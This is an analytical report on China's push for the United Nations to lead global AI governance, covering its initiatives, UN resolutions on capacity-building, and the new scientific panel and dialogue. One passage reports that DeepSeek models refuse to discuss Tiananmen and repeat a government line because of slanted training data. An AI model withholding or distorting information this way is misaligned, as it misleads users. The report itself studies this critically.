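# China's proposal that the United Nations lead global AI governance

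## What China proposes and how its wording has changed

China's government says the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide, with every country taking part as an equal and poorer countries getting help to catch up. It has argued this since 2023, when smaller groups of mostly rich countries were already writing AI principles. This general position has barely changed, but what China wants the UN to build has. In October 2023 it backed talks on an international institution to govern AI, but its main policy text of July 2025 does not call for them.

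The UN General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote, so developing countries hold a large majority. Its resolutions can create new bodies and show what most governments want, but on a subject like AI they do not bind states. The UN Security Council has 15 members, and the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a decision. The Council can impose obligations on every country, but only on matters of international peace and security.

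In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments committed to a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that China had fully backed the Compact, according to a UN transcript.

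### The Security Council statement of July 2023

Britain chaired the Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Guterres called there for a new UN entity on AI, according to VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and offered five principles, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). He did not directly take up Guterres's idea.

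The principles were ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Under ethics, Zhang asked that countries be free to set AI rules that fit their own conditions, stage of development and culture. Safety meant that people could pause AI at critical moments and that machines would not kill on their own. Fairness meant giving developing countries equal access to AI and a greater say in decisions. Zhang also urged states not to seek military hegemony through AI and suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts.

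The sharpest passage concerned technology restrictions. In the UN's record, Zhang accuses "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' progress. Another English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), uses the singular, "a certain developed country". Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so this may just be a translator's choice. But the singular would point to the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China nine months earlier.

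The American delegate spoke next and said, without naming any country, that no member state should use AI to censor or repress people. Brazil's ambassador objected to the venue, arguing that most of AI's effects will be civilian and that governments should therefore avoid treating it mainly as a security matter. The ambassador said the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was better suited to a long discussion. China has since done much of its work in the General Assembly, including a 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building.

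### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the language in China's AI texts comes from four broader foreign-policy programmes of President Xi Jinping. The Global Development Initiative (2021) puts economic development at the centre of international politics. The Global Security Initiative (2022) holds that no country should seek security at the expense of others, and the Global Civilization Initiative (2023) rejects ranking one culture or political system above another. In 2025 Xi added the Global Governance Initiative, which is based on "sovereign equality", the principle that states large and small have the same standing. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in June 2026, presents the four as parts of one framework.

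The white paper also helps explain "true multilateralism", a phrase Chinese diplomats often use but seldom define. In the paper, multilateralism means that all countries consult and decide together, with the UN as the primary platform. The paper contrasts this with unilateral action, dominance by a few countries, and bloc politics. By this definition, an agreement among a few dozen like-minded governments does not qualify, however good its terms are.

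China included AI in this framework before it had a separate AI initiative. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), issued in February, lists AI fifteenth among twenty priorities for cooperation. China launched the separate initiative in October, and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) linked it to the three programmes that then existed.

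### The demands of the 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative) on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador asked the UN to circulate the text to all members under five agenda items, including cybercrime and the treaty banning biological weapons (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Any member state can request circulation, which does not imply that other members endorse the text.

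The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about two pages long. Near the top, it says that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. It also says that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs or "social order".

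China also calls for an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size, strength or social system. It asks for shared knowledge and open-source release, and opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. The equal-rights language lets China, which lacks the best chips because the United States will not sell them, make common cause with small developing countries that cannot afford chips.

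On safety, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with stricter treatment for more dangerous uses. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The text doesn't set risk thresholds or say who would do the testing.

China proposes that developing countries have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, along with practical assistance. It wants decisions to rest on consensus, reached gradually and with "full respect" for differences in national policy. Consensus lets any determined government hold up a rule it dislikes, so a body that worked this way could include every country but would struggle to constrain a major AI power, including China.

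### From an "institution" to a "main channel"

The 2023 Initiative ends with its most ambitious line, about an international institution to govern AI. That line looks like an exception when compared with the texts before and after it. The fullest later text is the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 (the 2025 Action Plan), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Date and text | Source | International arrangement that China backs |
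|---|---|---|
| February 2023, security concept paper | Chinese government | "an international mechanism with broad participation" |
| July 2023, Security Council statement | UN Security Council | A "central coordinating role" for the UN; an international mechanism open to all |
| October 2023, the 2023 Initiative | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Discussions within the UN to establish "an international institution to govern AI" |
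| July 2025, the 2025 Action Plan | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The UN as "the main channel"; a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| June 2026, white paper on global governance | China's State Council Information Office | A "central role" for the UN on AI; the UN as "main channel" for cyberspace and digital governance |

China issued the Shanghai Declaration at its World AI Conference in July 2024, between the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. The declaration also supported the UN as the main channel and called for a global governance "mechanism," so China had returned to the weaker noun within nine months of the Initiative.

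The 2025 Action Plan applies the phrase "main channel" to "global digital governance", which includes AI, rather than to AI governance specifically. The phrase appears in point 11, which is about carrying out the Global Digital Compact. The same point supports the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a meeting, so neither can make rules. The white paper uses "main channel" for cyberspace and digital matters and the vaguer "central role" for AI.

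One possible reason the institution disappeared from China's wording is that UN members chose other arrangements. China had only ever supported discussions about an institution, and UN members held their discussions and settled on a panel and a dialogue in September 2024. A government that wants to look loyal to the UN has good reason to endorse what the UN agreed.

The other possible explanation is that China moved the idea to a new organization. On the day the 2025 Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) based in Shanghai, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres lent this explanation some support in July 2026 when he called WAICO the "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. The two explanations could both be true, and it is impossible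 to tell from the texts alone how much weight each should carry.

The 2025 Action Plan also focuses far more than the 2023 text on building data centres, power supply, shared datasets and technical standards, and on using AI in public services. It still calls for safety assessment, traceability and respect for sovereignty, but it drops the attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures, as well as the passages on military AI and on manipulating public opinion. It also replaces human control with "controllability". These changes may be partly because the plan was issued in the name of an international conference with foreign guests. The combative tone returned a year later in the white paper, which complains of "small yards with high walls" and of a major power that quits international organisations and withholds their funding.

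China has recently asked the UN for rules again in one area, cybersecurity. On 4 November 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to a British intelligence report's forecast that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao called the accusation speculative and said that cybersecurity risks from AI require new rules made at the UN, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). Mao did not specify a UN body or the content of such rules. The remark was a retort at a press briefing, and it reads more like an attempt to shift the argument to terms that favour China than a worked-out proposal.

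### Why the UN, and what China does elsewhere

China says it prefers the UN because only the UN includes everyone. This is true, and the choice also suits China. When Britain listed its partners in AI governance at the July 2023 debate, the list included the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the Group of Seven (G7) and the Council of Europe. China belonged to none of them. At the UN, it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and long-standing ties with the developing countries that form a majority in the General Assembly. It also pays more of the UN's regular budget than it used to, with its share rising from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, according to the white paper.

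Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as balancing global ambitions with financial restraint. Working through the UN may suit that balance, since it already exists and its 193 members share its costs.

Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, offers a harsher explanation in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Basu writes that Beijing "increasingly believes it can control" the UN, and that the American retreat from international technology bodies has given China an opening. But Basu also observes that developing countries have not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy, even where they buy Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars. That is hard to reconcile with control of the UN, though China could more plausibly be said to influence its agenda.

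Although China prefers the UN, it has also taken part in the AI summits that governments have held outside the UN system since 2023. The host country of each summit draws up the guest list. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, China signed the summit declaration alongside the United States. In Seoul in May 2024, it joined the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

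China endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) lists it among the 86 signatories, along with the United States. Accounts conflict on whether Beijing sent an official delegation, and the signature does not resolve this, because India held the text back for a day after the meeting to gather more signatures. Signing committed countries to little, because the declaration contained only voluntary measures. The United States was listed as a signatory on the Saturday, a day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, used the words "totally reject global governance of AI" to describe the American position.

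On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the Group of 20 (G20), the forum of the largest economies. It would cover human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). China does not appear to have responded publicly in the days that followed. It may find this proposal harder to reject. It could not easily dismiss the G20 as a club that excludes it, since it is a member and its white paper praises the forum. Its 2023 Initiative also calls for human control of AI. If China objects, it will have to argue that such rules belong at the UN or dispute their content.

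### Does "sovereignty" mean censorship?

The most serious criticism of China's wording concerns what sovereignty protects. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and that its diplomacy at the UN legitimizes this approach while its technology exports put it into practice. The argument draws on China's history of building the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and of defending for years a state's right to do so. Basu adds that a Chinese language model might suppress material on the right to protest wherever someone runs it.

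The 2023 Initiative would require suppliers to obey the laws of each country they sell to. A government that censors could therefore require a foreign AI company to censor too, and the Initiative gives the company no principle on which to refuse. Its ban on interfering with another country's "social order" is broad enough to cover a chatbot that answers truthfully about a massacre. Freedom and democracy appear in a list of common values, and there are provisions on privacy and discrimination, but neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan contains the words "human rights" or any protection for speech. Britain's principles at the July 2023 debate included human rights.

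Other parts of the wording weaken the criticism, or at least its strongest version. The duty to obey local law also applies to Chinese exporters, so a country that protects speech could invoke it against a Chinese model that censors. Point 13 of the 2025 Action Plan endorses "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies and researchers take part alongside governments, the same term Washington used for the open internet. Basu concedes that governments adopting Chinese-style censorship have mostly done so for their own domestic reasons. The wording permits state control of information and shields it from outside complaint, but does not require any country to adopt such control. The claim that China intends to spread it is based on China's conduct at home and in earlier disputes over the internet.

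China's answer is that countries may choose for themselves. Zhang said this about national AI rules in July 2023. In August 2026 another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that all countries have the right to choose their partners according to national conditions and called for respect for their "digital sovereignty", as reported in Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Lin was responding to a report that Washington would tell members of an American-led AI partnership that they could not also join duplicative initiatives. China's answer is a strong response to that kind of pressure, but a weaker one to Basu. Governments exercise the rights of "countries", and the people whose speech a government restricts may have had no part in the choice.

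## The UN resolution and programmes on AI capacity-building

China's clearest success on AI at the UN is a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, and even the United States co-sponsored it. But the resolution is non-binding and provides no funding, so its practical effect depends on what China and others have done since.

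### The American and Chinese resolutions

On 11 March 2024, the United States and 54 other countries tabled *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), the draft that became resolution 78/265, the UN's first on AI. The General Assembly adopted it ten days later without a vote, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024). China was not an original sponsor but signed on at the last minute, according to *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (Bloomberg, 2024).

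On 25 June 2024, China tabled its own draft resolution in the UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Its 27 initial co-sponsors included Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Cuba and Iran, but no Western country. The United States joined before adoption, as Bloomberg reported, so China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

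| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Main subject | Safe AI for sustainable development, including national rules and safeguards | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Characteristic terms | "Safe, secure and trustworthy"; human rights; testing before deployment | "Capacity-building"; equal opportunities; a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
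| Sponsors of the draft | 55 | 28 |
| Final co-sponsors | 123 | 143 |

The figure of 123 comes from ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, and the figure of 143 comes from China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. The four countries that sponsored both drafts from the start were Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia.

The American text goes much further on safeguards. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also encourages testing before deployment, ways for outsiders to report faults and misuse, and labels on AI-generated content. The Chinese text leaves out nearly all of this, though it repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and refers several times to human rights, unlike the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. It does not use the word "sovereignty",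 although Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The nearest equivalent is a repeated reference to countries' "needs, policies and priorities".

China probably accepted some of this wording to win broad support. Its diplomats held four rounds of consultations with member states, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The Assembly then adopted the 25 June draft unchanged, which suggests that the bargaining was over by then. Human rights language in a non-binding text commits China to little, but the episode shows that China will drop favourite phrases at the UN when it wants support from nearly all member states.

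China also got language it could use against the United States. One passage expresses concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. It names no country, but China may well have had American export controls in mind. Another passage calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. On the day the resolution was adopted, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role and then attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. ABC News reported that Fu said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

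### What resolution 78/311 asks for

The resolution encourages governments to include AI in their development plans and to give poorer countries more money and technical help. It suggests training courses, joint laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. It also encourages technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can still refuse to share it. The resolution does not cover military AI.

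The UN General Assembly asked UN agencies to carry out research, report on progress and offer tailored help, all within their existing mandates and resources. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face, again with no extra money.

Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, but on AI it recognizes only that the UN has "an important role to play" in capacity-building. A government could therefore co-sponsor the text without accepting China's view that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance.

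It is hard to tell how much UN activity the resolution has produced. The UN planned meetings for late 2025 on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, according to its progress-tracking page, *Objective 5.7*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, lists AI training, mentoring and fellowships across the UN system, but presents the list as a response to a different UN text, the outcome of a 2025 review of digital development. Much of this work might have gone ahead without China's resolution.

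### The 2024 plan and the Group of Friends

China followed the resolution with a programme of its own. At a UN meeting in September 2024, Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the 2024 capacity-building plan). It has ten actions in five areas:

- **Infrastructure:** working with other countries on AI and digital networks.
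- **Industry:** joint research on models, open-source communities and the use of AI across the economy, which China calls "AI Plus".
- **Training:** courses for developing countries, online and in person.
- **Data:** language resources and better data infrastructure.
- **Safety:** sharing methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

Most of these are offers to cooperate, with no budget or deadline. In the speech, Wang gave a number and a date for only one, a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. He also proposed a "group of friends", the UN's term for an informal circle of countries interested in a subject.

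China set up the promised group within about ten weeks. China and Zambia chaired the first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building in New York on 3 December 2024. More than 80 countries sent representatives, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Some may have attended only to observe.

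The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 five months before this group existed, so Basu is wrong that the group tabled it. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* correctly describes the group as a follow-up to the resolution. The confusion is understandable because Zambia was an original sponsor of the resolution and now co-chairs the group.

The group's visible work consists mainly of meetings. A side event in May 2025 drew over 100 people from more than 70 countries and international organizations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025). A meeting a year later drew over 120 people from more than 50 countries and organizations, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation*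 (2026). The drop may mean little, because a founding meeting naturally attracts more countries than a discussion of science and engineering. Fu said in 2026 that the group had advanced capacity-building through practical projects, but the Fudan account names none. According to that account, countries' representatives praised the group and hoped for "practical measures".

It is less clear whether China kept its promise of ten workshops and seminars. China and the UN held a first workshop in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, and Guterres spoke at the opening, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024). This workshop preceded Wang's promise. A second opened in Beijing in May 2025 with officials and experts from nearly 40 countries and international organizations, Sun (2025) reported for the state broadcaster CGTN. The third, in October 2025, drew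 participants from 20 countries, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) shows that the numbered series had reached only its third workshop with ten weeks of the year left. China had promised ten events, but they did not all have to belong to one series, so other seminars could make up the difference. The three workshops show that China provided some training, but not that it met its target.

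### The pledges of July 2026

Xi made a larger set of promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, said that China would do the following for developing countries:

- **Training:** provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years.
- **Centres:** set up centres for applying AI with six groups of countries: the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and CELAC, the bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries.
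- **Weather warnings:** enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese warning system that relies on AI.

Xi did not give a budget, name the 30 countries or say how long the courses would last. The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country if spread evenly over more than 100 developing countries, and a place might mean a few days in a seminar. This could still help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it will not train a country's engineers.

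Some of this work had started before the speech. China had an AI centre with BRICS, which Basu dates to January 2025. In June 2026, weather officials from more than 30 countries attended a five-day course in Shanghai on AI-based warnings, the second such course, according to Wang Xin (2026), in *Training course on intelligent platform draws 30-nation delegation*. If the same countries now receive MAZU, the pledge will partly extend an existing programme, which makes it more credible than a promise that starts from nothing.

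On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas. They include data, computing power, open-source development, applications and digital talent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad. It chose the examples itself, so they may show what its best projects look like but are weak evidence of what a typical one looks like.

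Less than five months have passed, too little time to judge a five-year pledge. Nearly all the evidence about the older programmes comes from Chinese ministries, state media and partner institutions, and consists of counts of events and participants. There appears to be no independent study of whether the officials who attended later wrote better AI policies or ran better public services.

### Open models as a form of help

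China's most useful contribution may have come from its companies. At a dialogue hosted by Brookings, an American think tank, on 23 July 2026, an unnamed speaker suggested that China had delivered more capacity-building through open-source model releases than through diplomatic commitments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the discussion, gives no figures to support the remark.

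The claim is still plausible. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model, run it without paying for each use and adapt it to a local language or task. This does not require attending a seminar in Shanghai. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, notes that Chinese open models are increasingly being adopted in parts of the developing world.

But a free model does not come with the computers to run it or the people to adapt it, which the poorest countries lack most. The supply of free models also depends on companies, and participants in the same dialogue saw Chinese firms moving towards a mix of open and closed releases under commercial pressure, according to Tanner and colleagues. A government that builds its public services on these models has no guarantee that the next version will be open.

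### Markets, standards and censorship

Critics argue that China's help serves its own companies and political system. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the most detailed case in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and their main concern is American competitiveness.

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that supplying digital infrastructure can give Chinese companies an advantage in foreign markets. Chinese firms offer data centres, models and developer tools at low prices, while Chinese advisers help the ministries that write the rules. A government may then copy Chinese rules because they fit the equipment it has bought. Chinese products already comply with those rules, but an American company would have to build a special version, censor its existing product or leave the market. Wong and Fedasiuk write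 that Chinese firms have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017.

China almost certainly has a commercial motive, and does little to hide it. The 2024 capacity-building plan combines training with industrial cooperation, and an economic planning agency led the 2026 plan. But many aid donors hope to win customers, and the country receiving help does not necessarily lose when American firms do. Even Basu says that Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones. Basu worries more about dependence, because a supplier embedded in a country's digital systems gains leverage over how that country uses them.

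There is less evidence that Chinese rules are spreading. It would be worrying if another country adopted something like China's standard for training data. Under that standard, developers sample 4,000 items from each data source and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes politically unwelcome material. Wong and Fedasiuk do not name a country that has copied it, but they cite announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for ASEAN. The content of these agreements matters more than their number, because a shared technical standard may have nothing to do with politics.

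The censorship charge is stronger when it concerns the models themselves. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 and repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. They say the political slant comes from the training data, so it remains even when researchers run a copy on their own machines and remove the basic filters. Skilled developers can retrain an open model to reduce the slant, but a ministry that needs outside help to use AI is unlikely to have such developers or to notice what a model leaves out. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) also warn, in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, that China is exporting its approach to AI governance, with consequences for free speech.

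If open models are China's main contribution, its most useful form of help is also the one most likely to spread censorship to other countries. The workshops and UN meetings attract much of the diplomatic attention, but they probably matter less, both as help and as a means of spreading censorship.

Developing countries have their own reasons to accept the help. In a UN consultation before the July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many developing countries also take help from more than one side. Zambia sponsored both the American and the Chinese drafts in 2024. Kazakhstan was an original sponsor of the Chinese draft. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains, according to Tanner and colleagues. A month later it signed the agreement to create WAICO, Fortune (2026) reported.

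The United States has begun to compete for the same countries, with plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Rival offers give a country like Zambia some power to bargain over price, control of its data and what a model may output, as long as neither Beijing nor Washington makes it choose between them.

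## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

China supports both of the UN's new AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and risks little because neither can make rules. It has taken up dangerous AI incidents with the United States rather than at the UN, and it has accepted very few limits on AI weapons in any forum.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Two were Chinese: Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building capacity,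 a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN. The members considered a full international agency for AI but did not recommend one at that stage.

Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact the same month. They asked the Secretary-General to work out options for voluntary financing instead of creating the fund. China's written contribution to the Compact, in May 2023, had called for respect for sovereignty online and more help for developing countries.

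It took another 11 months to settle how the two bodies would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, and the United States did not force a vote.

In UN debates China often makes joint statements with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, as "the Group of 77 and China", which makes its own demands hard to separate from the bloc's. Speaking for them when the resolution passed, Iraq's delegate listed sovereignty, equity, transparency, "robust capacity-building" and a real role for developing countries in decisions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The delegate added that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean it had given up its priorities.

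Developing countries got much of what they wanted. The Panel has to reflect different regions, and one of the Dialogue's four themes is bridging AI divides through capacity-building and digital access, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. But neither body has a fund to pay for computers or training. The European Union (EU) also got its priorities, which were the Panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to companies and civil society.

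### What the two bodies can do

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it produces | An annual report on the evidence, and shorter briefs | A meeting, and a summary by two co-chairs |
| What it cannot do | Prescribe policy, make rules or inspect companies | Adopt rules that bind states |
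| How long it has | Members' terms end on 11 February 2029 | One more session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 |

Resolution 79/325 also restricts both bodies to non-military AI.

The Panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that the United States accounts for roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 percent, according to Tanner and colleagues. It also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The Panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the evidence.

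### The vote on the Panel's members

The consensus of August 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when Guterres's list of 40 experts came before the General Assembly and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 members did not vote.

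The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Uruguay's delegate, replying for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had long asked for frameworks that include developing countries fairly, and regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". China's delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his ties to a state-owned bank.

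Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applications. Resolution 79/325 allows no country more than two members. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. The American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both computer scientists.

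The episode is a fair test of Basu's claim that Beijing "increasingly believes it can control" the UN, and it counts against the claim. China was on the winning side of the vote, but so were the EU's members and most American allies in Asia, so the vote cannot show that China controlled the result. The selection of Panel members doesn't show Chinese control either, since China got the same number of seats as the United States and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, heads the ITU, one of the three reviewing bodies. The Panel then gave one of the seven parts of its report to human rights, information and democracy, a topic Beijing is unlikely to have chosen.

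Basu wrote about what Beijing believes, which a vote cannot show. But the essay's evidence is China's support for UN processes, and a government can support a process simply because it expects to influence it. China does have such influence. Capacity-building, its favourite subject, has a secure place in both bodies, largely because most developing countries want it there too.

### The first Global Dialogue

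The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gave a higher count of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), and Tanner and colleagues say all 193 UN member states took part.

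In the session on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked governments to uphold the UN as the main channel and focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). Jia also defined digital sovereignty, a term China more often leaves vague, as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. This definition covers buying technology but leaves out the control of information that worries China's critics. It would appeal to any government that uses both American and Chinese models.

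In the EU's speech, Roberto Viola called for AI grounded in international human rights law and for a Panel free of outside pressure, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The United States regards the meeting as an overreach but took part at working level, sending Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, whose remarks stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

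Governments were a receptive audience for China. In the six months of consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. This is partly because most of them represent countries that build no advanced AI, and they are more likely to worry about being left without it than about losing control of it. A UN process run by governments will therefore tend towards China's agenda with little effort from China.

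The co-chairs' summary gave China some of what it wanted. It says that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, and it calls for sustained investment. It also says that everyone must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary calls the UN "a distinctive convening platform", meaning a place to meet. The co-chairs did not go as far as calling it the main channel through which governments settle AI governance questions.

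Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against letting it become two days of scripted national statements. Some participants in the Brookings discussion later that month found the discussions in Geneva abstract, but others called the meeting the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance.

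The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, although the Panel's members will have almost two more years to serve. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the Panel will still be writing reports after the meetings they are meant for have ended.

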